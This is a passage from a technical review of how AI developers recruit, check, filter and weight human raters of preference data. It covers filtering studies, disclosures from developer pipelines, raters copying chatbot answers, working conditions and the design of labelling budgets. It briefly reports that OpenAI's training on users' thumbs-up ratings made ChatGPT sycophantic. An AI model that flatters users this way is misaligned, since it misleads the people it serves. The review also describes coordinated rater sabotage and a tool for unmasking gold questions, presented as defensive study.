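Developers may not be able to avoid inconsistent raters by recruiting certain kinds of people. Ghafouri and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of 97 PluriHarms raters, including age, education, income, politics and psychological traits, and none predicted the inconsistency ratio at the 5% significance level. Differences between raters accounted for only about 11% of the remaining variation, while differences between themes accounted for about half. Rewriting the questions on difficult topics may therefore reduce inconsistency more than replacing raters.

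Li and colleagues found that raters' traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm scores. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower scores. Screening on such traits could shift the opinions in a dataset without making its raters more consistent.

### Whose labels filters remove

Many filters compare raters with each other instead of with their own earlier answers. Fleisig and colleagues tested three of these filters on two datasets with known spammers. One dataset contained safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. The filters were average agreement with other raters, MACE, and CrowdTruth, which measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items.

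On the survey, no filter classified raters more accurately than treating everyone as honest, so at every cutoff the filters removed at least as many honest people as spammers. On the safety ratings, MACE and average agreement did best when they removed the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. Removing more than about 5% generally moved the average label away from that of the honest raters, so dropping the less consistent half of a pool is extreme by this standard.

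The filters failed partly because they were designed on the assumption that spammers answer randomly. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer. If "safe" is the most common label, someone who always clicks it agrees with the majority more often than a thoughtful dissenter does.

A filter can remove one group more than others in one dataset but not in another. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, applied CrowdTruth to ratings of offensive comments from people who gave their political affiliation. In one dataset it removed 12 of 232 Republicans (5.2%), but only 3 of 352 Democrats and 2 of 219 Independents (both 0.9%). In the other, it removed between 3% and 4% of each group. The difference in the first dataset is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show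 whether the Republicans removed were careless or had unusual views. In a third dataset, *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found no significant difference between conservatives, moderates and liberals in how well they agreed with the majority.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, describes cleaning data after collection as a second point at which minority views can disappear. The risk is real, but the mixed political results suggest that developers should check each dataset for it instead of assuming it. A developer that hires only raters who agree with its own staff runs the same risk before collecting any labels.

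Filtering is less accurate when bad raters coordinate. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated the system that lets users of the social network X rate corrections to posts. The system's filter removes raters with low helpfulness scores. When bad raters coordinated, most of the raters it removed were honest, even when it also removed many of the bad ones. Turning the filter off made little difference to the system's error rate.

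### Modelling groups of raters

If disagreement reflects real differences, a developer can try to preserve it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead, because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both be right. One approach is to give more attention to the people a text affects. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that identifies which group a statement targets and predicts how members of that group would rate it. If the prediction differs from the majority label, the majority may be wrong.

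*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by giving each item a separate true label for each group of raters. A person who regularly disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group can therefore still count as reliable.

In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, NUTMEG's estimates of raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulated data suited NUTMEG because every member of a group held the same view. The minority's labels were harder to recover because each item had only five labels, and with random assignment about a third of items would get none from the minority.

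NUTMEG also depends on choosing the right groups. In PluriHarms, rater traits explain so little of the variation that demographic groups would miss most of the disagreement. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could group raters by behaviour instead, but colluding raters might then look like a minority with a sincere view. Tolerant methods don't need groups, but their error can't fall below a level set by the differences between honest raters.

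### Separating error from real disagreement

Not all disagreement between raters is valuable, because some of it is error. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. When they later reviewed their own labels and explanations, the number of items with more than one accepted label dropped. It dropped further after they reviewed each other's. Peer review may also remove some unusual but valid readings, so the raters' rejection of their own labels is the stronger evidence of error.

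Having raters label items again takes less work than collecting explanations. If two raters each give the same answers months apart but disagree with each other, carelessness probably isn't the cause. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six raters labeled some of the same images again after five months. Their new judgments correlated at 0.788 with their old ones, significantly higher than the correlation between different raters, so at least some of the disagreement was stable.

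A changed answer is weaker evidence of error. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) found that one expert's repeated labels of the same text varied even where more than one reading was legitimate. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, raters' scores and rankings from the same trial agreed on the favourite of four models only 68.8% of the time. Chance would give 25%, so the raters had real preferences but expressed them imprecisely.

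Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. This many repeats is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary raters or to catch spammers who always give the same answer.

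## What developers and raters report from working pipelines

Most of the labels that train commercial models are private, so nobody outside the companies can check them for unreliable raters. Outsiders learn about working pipelines mainly from developers' papers, which now contain much less about raters than they used to, and from raters who talk to journalists and unions.

### How developers choose and check raters

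The most detailed accounts date from 2020 to 2024. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons of summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how it collected feedback for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) covers Anthropic's early preference data, and *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) covers Meta's. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) documents the NVIDIA dataset used in several of the experiments above.

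| Project | Screening | Labels per comparison | Agreement | Removal | Rater identities published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Paid training, then a minimum speed and rate of agreement with researchers | Usually 1 | 73% with researchers, 72% between raters | Lowest performers fired | Yes, as codes |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Agreement with researchers on rankings and sensitive text (soft cutoff of 75%), plus a writing test | Usually 1 | About 73% between raters | None described | No, labels are private |
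| Anthropic, 2022 | Spot checks of writing | 1 | About 63% with researchers | A few raters banned, weakest preferences dropped | No |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Four tests, including agreement with staff on more than 26 of 31 questions | Apparently 1 | Not reported | None described for preference raters | No, labels are private |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Vendor's screening | 3 to 5 | Kappa of 0.79 after filtering | "Untrusted" raters and those who often disagreed with others; about half of all labels | No |

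Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so HelpSteer2's figure isn't comparable with the percentages. MultiPref is still unusual in letting outsiders study individual raters.

On one set of summaries, OpenAI's raters agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. An agreement rate of 73% doesn't mean that 27% of the labels are wrong. On comparisons they had discussed, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time, so much of the disagreement seems to have come from missed details or different readings of the task, although discussion can also make people conform.

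It is hard to tell how much the screening tests contributed. Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters from the same vendors without screening them, to see whether people who hadn't supplied the training data liked the model's outputs. The unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones. There is no sign that screening raised agreement, but the figures don't show that it backfired either, because the two groups may have judged different comparisons and part of the screening aimed to find people who notice sensitive content.

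Meta's test looks much stricter. OpenAI's raters agreed with its researchers 73% of the time, and someone who agreed with Meta's staff at that rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting the 27 out of 31 needed to pass. Either the questions were much clearer than ordinary comparisons or nearly everyone failed. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of developers' documents, Chalkidis (2025) adds that the tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers.

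Raters who pass a test on clear questions can still disagree on ordinary ones. For *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, researchers gave 50 candidates ten easy comparisons and recruited 16 who got at least nine right. On the real comparisons, each rater's agreement with the others averaged only about 67%.

### What happened when developers filtered

Stiennon and colleagues came closest to directly testing rater filtering in a working pipeline. Leaving out raters with poor agreement rates did not improve their reward model, and leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse.

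Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. A label that is right 65% of the time is still worth having, but by the $(2p-1)^2$ measure used earlier, it carries about a fifth as much information as one that is right 85% of the time.

OpenAI still fired its lowest performers, which makes sense because better raters can label the later batches. Deleting past labels might have helped more with a worse pool, since OpenAI had already screened and trained these raters and probably had few random clickers or saboteurs left. The paper gives no figures for the comparison.

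An earlier OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), deleted more data. It used quality-control questions and discarded the data from low-quality raters. The raters still matched the researchers' choice among four options only 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. By 2020 OpenAI was training raters itself, holding office hours and calling some of them to discuss disagreements.

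Stiennon and colleagues also found that taking the most common answer of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone, researchers included, independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, two people would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. The observed 77% is close to that, so these raters' errors were probably mostly independent. Even so, OpenAI usually bought one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

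Anthropic relied more on tolerance. Bai and colleagues assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and hoped that a large and varied dataset would do as well as a smaller, carefully checked one. Their raters agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. Yet on about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model trained on these labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Training seems to have averaged out some individual mistakes, but it couldn't remove shared ones, such as the raters' tendency to prefer responses with web links that didn't work.

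This pipeline would have been easy to sabotage, although there is no sign that anyone tried. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data and chose their own topics, so one dishonest rater could have supplied every label on a subject.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA filtered far more heavily. If three raters' helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, which happened for roughly a fifth of the samples, two more people scored it. The team then kept the three scores that agreed most. The vendor also removed labels from raters it didn't trust. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71, then to 0.79 after the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which raters still disagreed widely.

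Some of that rise was automatic. If five people each flip a coin, at least three will get the same result, so the three who agree most will always agree perfectly. The team also clarified its guidelines during the project, which probably helped. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), agreement rose without filtering when raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

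A reward model trained on the filtered HelpSteer2 data scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer data, which had one rater per response. But HelpSteer2 also used different prompts, and its responses came from stronger models, so filtering may explain only part of the difference.

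### What newer reports leave out

These accounts are old, and developers have published little about raters since. Chalkidis examined documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Most of the detail about raters came from the early papers. He found nothing more from OpenAI on selecting raters after InstructGPT, and nothing in the reports on Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic states in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside platforms manage the raters, but not how those platforms test them.

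Liu and colleagues treat expert checking as the industry's main method of quality control, but without newer disclosures it is hard to know how many labels experts check. Some smaller projects publish more. *PLLuM* (2025), which covers a family of Polish language models, describes a qualification task and a pilot round with 100 gold questions. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which documents a later NVIDIA dataset, both vendors took measures to stop raters from using language models.

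### Raters who use AI

Some raters use language models anyway. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September report for the news site 404 Media, drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had been fired for using AI. One contractor admitted doing so and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. OpenAI declined to comment.

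To spot AI use, contractors who review other people's work look for repetitive words, overused em dashes and very fast completion. Under their instructions, they may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They also must not tell a rater why they suspect AI use, since that would make it easier to hide.

Most of these signs concern writing, such as a rater's critiques. When a rater copies a chatbot's choice between two responses, the only evidence is the choice itself and the time it took. Speed is weak evidence, because a skilled rater or one with a tight time limit may also be fast. Not telling raters why they were accused makes detection harder to evade, but it also leaves honest raters unable to answer the accusation.

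A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about either choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That is probably right for randomly assigned comparisons, but the damage could be much greater on a topic with few raters.

Anonymous testimony can establish that something happens, especially when other evidence supports it. The internal documents and Mercor's statement fit the contractors' account of people losing work for using AI, while the account of sabotage rests on one person's word. Neither account shows how common the behaviour is. One contractor said reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%, and nobody knows how many they missed.

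Measured rates of chatbot use come from other kinds of online work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarization task. The rate may differ for choosing between two responses, because a chatbot saves less typing there. Attention checks no longer offer much protection. In 2025, Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered online surveys and passed 99.8% of the attention checks.

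AI use at those rates would greatly reduce the value of having several raters label each item. Suppose 40% of raters copy their answers from the same chatbot, and the chatbot and the honest raters are each right 80% of the time. A majority of five raters is then wrong about 12% of the time, twice as often as if all their errors were independent. Gold questions wouldn't reveal the copiers, because both groups would score 80%.

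### How working conditions produce bad labels

Good raters can also give bad labels if they have too little time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Of the respondents who had a target time per task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The groups recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints are probably overrepresented, and some respondents did other kinds of data work.

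One worker for the vendor Telus described getting paid for five minutes when checking a video took ten. A rater in that position earns more by skimming, which gold questions and speed checks are supposed to catch. Liu and colleagues model the same problem as one of incentives, since careful reading takes the rater effort that the company can't observe directly. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a newspaper report about a rater whose time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, and began to doubt the quality of her work.

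Quality scores also give raters an incentive to guess the reviewer's answer instead of giving their own. Only 14% of the workers in the union survey found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. One rater described having to be 97% accurate under instructions that didn't cover the range of responses raters saw. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time when comparing summaries. On comparisons that subjective, a rater could reach 97% only by predicting what the reviewer would say, which would hide honest disagreement from the developer.

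Appeals don't always correct mistakes. A former worker for the platform Outlier, an expert in business, recalled being marked down by a reviewer who had no such expertise. Managers often advised raters to raise their average by completing more tasks instead of appealing. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of people who commission data work, argues that these people tend to mention data workers only when blaming them as "bad actors".

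Rules about skipping tasks are harder to get right. According to the union report, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised content they couldn't judge, but in late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood. Limiting skips makes it harder for coordinated raters to choose their targets, but it also gives medical questions to people who can't tell whether the answer is correct.

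Work can also disappear without warning, even for the specialists who, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), can earn $150 an hour or more. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI, describes a rater, given the pseudonym Katya, whose first Mercor project stopped two days after she started. The company later offered her another project, evaluating chatbot conversations. She joined at 45 minutes' notice on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. A recruitment test can't measure how well someone reads at the end of a shift like that.

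None of these accounts measures how much the labels would improve if raters had better working conditions. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality work on a platform where they could pay by the hour, but workers on Mechanical Turk, who are paid per task, produced data faster. A developer could test the effect by giving some raters, chosen at random, more time and checking whether they answer repeated items more consistently than the rest.

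### Feedback from ordinary users

Developers also use feedback from people they don't pay. Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons drawn from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, where users vote on posts, and then trained them on its own raters' labels. Chatbot users can also give feedback by clicking a thumbs up or thumbs down.

Filtering by rater hardly works when users rate their own conversations. No two people judge the same response, and the developer can't easily slip in a gold question. Someone who leaves three ratings a year provides almost no data for checking their reliability, and a blocked user can open another account. Users also choose their own topics, so the developer loses the protection of random assignment, and organised groups can exploit this as they can on public leaderboards. Limiting each account's influence helps somewhat. OpenAI capped the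 number of prompts it took from each user for InstructGPT, and a developer could cap ratings in the same way.

Honest users with a shared bias may be a bigger problem than saboteurs. In May 2025, OpenAI reported that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training a ChatGPT update, and that this had probably helped make the model sycophantic. Users can sincerely prefer an agreeable answer, so neither removing dishonest raters nor using a loss function designed to tolerate random errors would have solved the problem.

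Developers can instead pay raters to judge users' conversations. Cox describes Project Lily, in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and critique the responses, partly to make sure they aren't too sycophantic. The developer then knows who gave each label and can assign the same conversation to several people. But the contractors may see users' personal information, and some may paste the conversations into another chatbot.

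## What each approach requires of a pipeline

A developer has to prepare for either approach before collecting labels. Afterwards, the developer cannot find out who gave an anonymous label or undo the effect of letting raters pick their own topics.

Both approaches need a rater ID on every label. A filter can't remove a rater without one. Tolerant methods need the IDs to benefit when the bad labels come from a limited group of raters, and Konstantinov and colleagues proved that merging the labels loses this advantage. This information is easy to lose by accident. *ResponseRank* (2025), which made smaller training sets from MultiPref, warns that picking comparisons at random can leave very few per rater, sometimes only one. It instead picked whole raters, with all their comparisons, until the set was large enough.

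Most of the other requirements use up labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on curating preference data for reward models, estimates that each human-labelled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At those prices, 100,000 labels cost $10,000 to $70,000.

### Spending 100,000 labels

Suppose the raters are 75% accurate and their errors are independent. If $e$ is the error rate of the labels used for training, each label is worth about $(1-2e)^2$ of an error-free one. With one label per pair, $e$ is 0.25 and each label is worth a quarter of an error-free one. A majority vote of five raters is right 89.6% of the time, so each majority label is worth 0.63, but the same labeling budget covers only a fifth as many pairs.

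| Design | Pairs | Worth in error-free labels | Shared pairs per rater, with 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 100,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Three labels per pair | 33,333 | 15,800 | 1,000 |
| Five labels per pair | 20,000 | 12,600 | 1,000 |
| Mixed design, described below | 91,430 | 23,400 | 100 |

For the same total number of labels, collecting one label per pair provides about twice as much information as collecting five per pair. The ratio is 3.3 if raters are 90% accurate and 1.5 if they are 60% accurate, so single labels are better in both cases as long as new pairs cost nothing to prepare.

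Part of the loss comes from majority voting. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on the majority vote with training on every label separately. In its simplest model, with $m$ labels per item, the variance of the learned classifier shrinks like $1/m$ with separate labels but only like $1/\sqrt{m}$ with votes. Voting also makes the model overconfident. When 75% of labels favour a response, about 90% of five-person votes do, which doubles the gap in reward from 1.1 to 2.2.

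Using separate labels is riskier than taking a majority vote. Cheng and colleagues find that if the model's assumptions about rater errors are wrong, extra labels per item stop improving its results but continue to improve those from the vote. It makes sense to store every label, since a developer can take a vote later.

Experiments mostly support single labels. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that one label per item is best when raters are at least 82.5% accurate. That is higher than the 75% assumed here, but in their experiments single labels were still best at much lower accuracies, including in a test where about four in five simulated raters guessed among ten kinds of image. However, *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) found that a neural network learned more efficiently when part of the budget was spent on checking the same labels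 several times.

The calculation also assumes that extra pairs are as useful as the first ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial data barely improved performance, whereas adding curated pairs did improve it.

### Overlap on a small random share

It is hard to judge raters when each pair has only one label. With no other labels on the same pair to compare, a Dawid-Skene model estimates that every rater is perfectly accurate.

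Khetan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing raters with the model being trained. They train a classifier on the single labels and estimate each rater's error rates from how often the rater disagrees with its predictions. They then retrain the classifier with each label weighted accordingly. Two rounds were enough in their experiments. The method works only if each rater labels many items and the classifier learns the right answers despite the noise. If most raters prefer long responses, the model will learn to score those responses higher, and the method will assign high error rates to the few raters who ignore length.

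A safer design gives most pairs one label and a small random share several. With 100 raters giving 1,000 labels each, the developer could divide the budget as follows:

- 90,000 pairs get one label each.
- 1,400 randomly chosen pairs get five labels each, from a different random group of raters every time. This gives each rater 70 such pairs.
- All 100 raters label the same 30 pairs, mixed in with their ordinary work.

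The 70 pairs are meant to catch random clickers. A 75% accurate rater agrees with another such rater 62.5% of the time, while a random clicker agrees with such a rater 50% of the time. If four other raters label each pair, about 70 pairs are enough to tell the two apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. Telling a 75% accurate rater from a 65% accurate one would take more than 400 pairs.

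The 30 common pairs help detect copying. Under the five-label scheme, any two raters share only about three pairs, too few to show that their answers are suspiciously similar. Two independent raters with 75% accuracy would almost never give the same answers on all 30 common pairs.

This design yields about 6% less information than the single-label design. Adding 20 gold questions and 20 hidden repeats per rater would use another 4% of the budget.

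The developer should collect more labels per pair if pairs are expensive to prepare. Three labels per pair are better than one when preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as labelling it, and five are better than one when it costs more than 1.6 times as much. This might apply if specialists write the prompts.

More overlap also makes sense when there is money left after every pair has been labelled. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) recommends labelling every item once and then spending the rest of the budget on extra labels for the most uncertain items.

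Some methods use less than one human label per item on average by having a model supply the missing answers. Liao and colleagues reached 80% accuracy on images with an average of 0.35 labels each, and Liu and Wang, who train a model to imitate each rater, sometimes needed only 0.1. A pipeline that used these methods for preference data would train partly on a model's guesses about what people prefer.

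### Keeping the tests secret

A fixed set of gold questions becomes less useful as raters learn it. Suppose there are 100 gold questions, each rater sees 40 of them, and five raters compare the questions they were given. About 35 of each rater's 40 will also have gone to someone else in the group. In a single-label design, each ordinary pair goes to only one person, so any pair that two of them have seen must be a gold question. The mixed design hides the gold questions somewhat, because the group would also have about 57 ordinary pairs in common. Enlarging the gold set to 1,000 questions helps more, since each rater would then share only about six of their 40 with the rest of the group.

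Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a tool that lets raters share information automatically. A browser plug-in sends the information to a shared server, which works out which questions are probably gold. The attack still worked when the questions appeared in random order or were generated by a program. Raters who used the tool spent more time on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, so overall quality went up. Saboteurs would presumably use the same information to give false answers only on the unchecked questions.

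A developer therefore has to keep replacing gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that if a reward model picks candidates for the new questions, experts should make the final choice. The developer should also remove questions that many otherwise accurate raters get wrong, because the official answer may be incorrect.

Hidden repeats are harder for raters to share with each other because each rater can have a different set. They need no official answer, and each one takes one extra label. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest other checks for problems that repeats miss. Rewording a question can reveal preferences that raters form on the spot, and randomising the order of presentation can reveal raters who take shortcuts. To find raters who understand "helpful" differently, a developer needs several items on the same concept and a record of who rated them.

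Raters can't prepare for an expert check if the developer chooses which labels to check after the raters have submitted them. But checking 100 labels from each of 100 raters takes 10,000 expert judgments, while a gold set of 1,000 questions takes 1,000 and can test everyone. Gold questions are therefore best for screening, and repeats are best for routine monitoring. Expert checks make most sense when a rater already looks suspicious or the topic is important.

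The square-root rule for the number of gold questions seems to come from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*. They studied estimates of quantities such as prices, not choices between two responses. The rule also assumes that gold questions are the only evidence about a rater's quality. A developer who also uses overlap and repeats may need fewer gold questions.

### Adaptive tests and performance pay

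A pipeline can test raters often at first and less often once they have done well. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tried this on a task where people drew boxes around faces in photographs. After each gold question, raters saw the correct boxes and their own score. The table gives the average overlap between their boxes and the correct ones.

| Testing scheme | Score |
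|---|---|
| No visible gold questions | 73.7% |
| Gold questions only at the start | 75.5% |
| One task in five, with a warning for poor work | 75.5% |
| One task in five, with a bonus for good work | 74.7% |
| Frequent at first, then one task in 20 | 75.7% |
| The same, with extra tests after a failure, performance tiers, bonuses and blocking | 79.3% |

The scheme that started with frequent tests used 11 gold questions over 100 tasks, compared with 20 for testing one task in five, and did at least as well. When all the tests came at the start, quality declined as raters did more work. The best scheme also showed raters their current average and tier, but it changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which one helped. The difference between the bonus and the warning was not statistically significant.

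Visible gold questions are harder to use for preference work because many pairs have no correct answer to show. They also train raters to follow the examples the developer chose, and the developer can't use a question as a hidden check on a rater who has already seen its answer.

Paying for performance can make results worse. In the same study, a low base payment with a bonus for images containing many faces reduced the score to 59.5%, probably because raters didn't want to do extra work without guaranteed pay. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that pay didn't affect quality in easy tasks, but improved it somewhat in tasks where more time or effort gives a better result. Moderately committed raters responded most, while those who were already very engaged, or not engaged at all, barely changed.

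In a theoretical analysis, Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the rater's score. They measure how much worse the developer does under each scheme than if it could observe effort directly. With $n$ labels checked, this shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under the threshold bonus and like $1/n$ under steadily rising pay. Going from 100 to 400 checks would therefore divide the shortfall by about 2.3 with the threshold bonus and by 4 with steadily rising pay. Either scheme should use only questions with clear answers, or it will pay raters to predict the reviewer's opinion.

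### Removing raters fairly

The developer should write the removal rule before seeing any scores, and the rule shouldn't remove anyone for a single failed test. In the earlier example of a 39-question test, about 14 of 100 raters failed, including four or five good ones. Retesting those 14 and removing only those who fail again would remove about nine weaker raters and probably no good ones. The second round needs only about 550 extra gold answers.

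A good rater may fail a second test for the same reason as the first, such as ambiguous instructions or a wrong official answer, so raters need a way to appeal. They can challenge an answer only if they can see it, which gives visible gold questions an advantage over hidden ones. The developer could show raters the questions they failed and then retire those questions, to avoid exposing any still in use. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal.

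The developer also has to decide whether to keep the labels the rater has already given. Deleting past labels is a bigger step than stopping someone's future work, and evidence that justifies one may not justify the other. If a careful rater became careless in week six, their labels from the first five weeks are still useful.

An audit should compare the removed raters with those who stayed, by topic and by any groups that matter for the product. It should also recalculate the majority judgments without the removed raters and compare the changes with those from removing the same number of raters at random. Without that comparison, the developer can't tell how many judgments changed only because there were fewer raters. Experts can then check a sample of the removed raters' labels in cases where the majority judgment changed.

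Removing individual pairs, as the best method in PrefCleanBench does, avoids the need for appeals but does nothing about the rater's next batch.

### Limiting bad raters without finding them

Tolerating bad raters requires a believable upper limit on how many there are, which a random sample can provide. If thorough checks on 60 randomly chosen raters find no saboteurs, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of raters are saboteurs, provided the checks would have caught them. Setting the limit too low leaves the method unprotected, and setting it too high makes some methods discard good labels.

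The limit has to hold for each topic as well as for the whole dataset. A coordinated group of five can reverse a 55% preference on a topic if it supplies 9.1% of the labels. To keep the group's share below that on average, the developer needs more than 55 raters on the topic, random assignment, and a cap that stops anyone from labelling much more than the others.

Capping each rater's share of the labels can make it harder to judge their accuracy. If 56 raters share the 560 labels on a rare topic, each gives only ten, which is too few to judge anyone's accuracy on that topic. Using fewer raters makes each one easier to test but gives each more influence over the results. For topics where mistakes would be serious, it may be better to pay for more labels.

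The developer can also cap the weight that a rater model gives each vote. With log-odds weights, a rater with an estimated accuracy of 99% gets a weight of 4.6 and a rater at 75% gets 1.1, so it takes five raters at 75% to outvote one at 99%. If the cap is 2.2, two raters at 75% can match any other rater. Liu and Wang cap a different kind of weight, which compensates for how rarely their method samples a rater. Their cap reduces random variation, and they prove that it adds bias only through the raters it affects.

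### Matching the measure to the rater

| Kind of rater | Main measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | About a dozen gold questions in the first batch, then no more work | Misses people who become careless later |
| Honest but mediocre | Lower weight, based on overlap | Precise weights need hundreds of shared pairs |
| Has a stable bias | Clearer instructions, plus gold questions that expose the bias | Removing a few people doesn't help if most share it |
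| Pastes in chatbot answers or copies a colleague | Comparing answers on common pairs | Can't distinguish copying from a shared tool |
| Belongs to a coordinated group | Random assignment, limits on skipping and caps by topic | Fails if the group can keep adding accounts |
| Lies about a chosen subject | Expert checks on close or high-stakes pairs | Experts also disagree on close pairs |

Expert checks catch subtle bad raters much better when the developer concentrates the checks on a topic. Suppose a rater lies about a topic that makes up 2% of the data, which comes to 20 of their 1,000 labels. If experts check a random 200 of the 2,000 labels on that topic, they have an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the lies. If they spread the 200 checks over all 100,000 labels, the chance falls to 4%. One disagreement with an expert is weak evidence of lying, but it is a good reason to check more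 of that rater's labels on the topic.

Random assignment and caps have to come first, because the developer can't apply them to labels that already exist. Early gold questions come next, so that random clickers do as little paid work as possible. The developer should check for copying before fitting a rater model, since the model estimates that raters are more accurate when their answers match. The next step is to weight the remaining raters, and then to have experts check the pairs where a wrong label would matter most. The developer should choose the training loss last, once they know what errors are left.

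Estimating the flip rate before filtering raters can cause new errors. Suppose a fifth of the raters click at random and the rest have a flip rate of 10%, so the overall flip rate is 18%. Removing the random raters lowers it to 10%, but a developer who still sets robust DPO's flip rate to 18% will overcorrect, turning a true preference of 80% into 87.5%.

The mixed design, in which some pairs have five labels and others have one, creates a similar problem. If the developer takes a majority vote on the pairs with five labels, the resulting labels are wrong about 10% of the time, while the single labels are wrong 25% of the time, so no single flip rate fits both. The developer can either set a separate flip rate for each kind of pair or train on every label individually.

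Filtering also gives the remaining raters more influence. If the developer removes 20 of 100 raters but keeps all five members of a coordinated group, the group's share of the pool rises from 5% to 6.25%. Collecting extra labels on uncertain pairs makes the raters who receive more of those pairs look less reliable, because they will disagree with others more often. The developer should therefore judge raters only on the pairs chosen at random for overlap.
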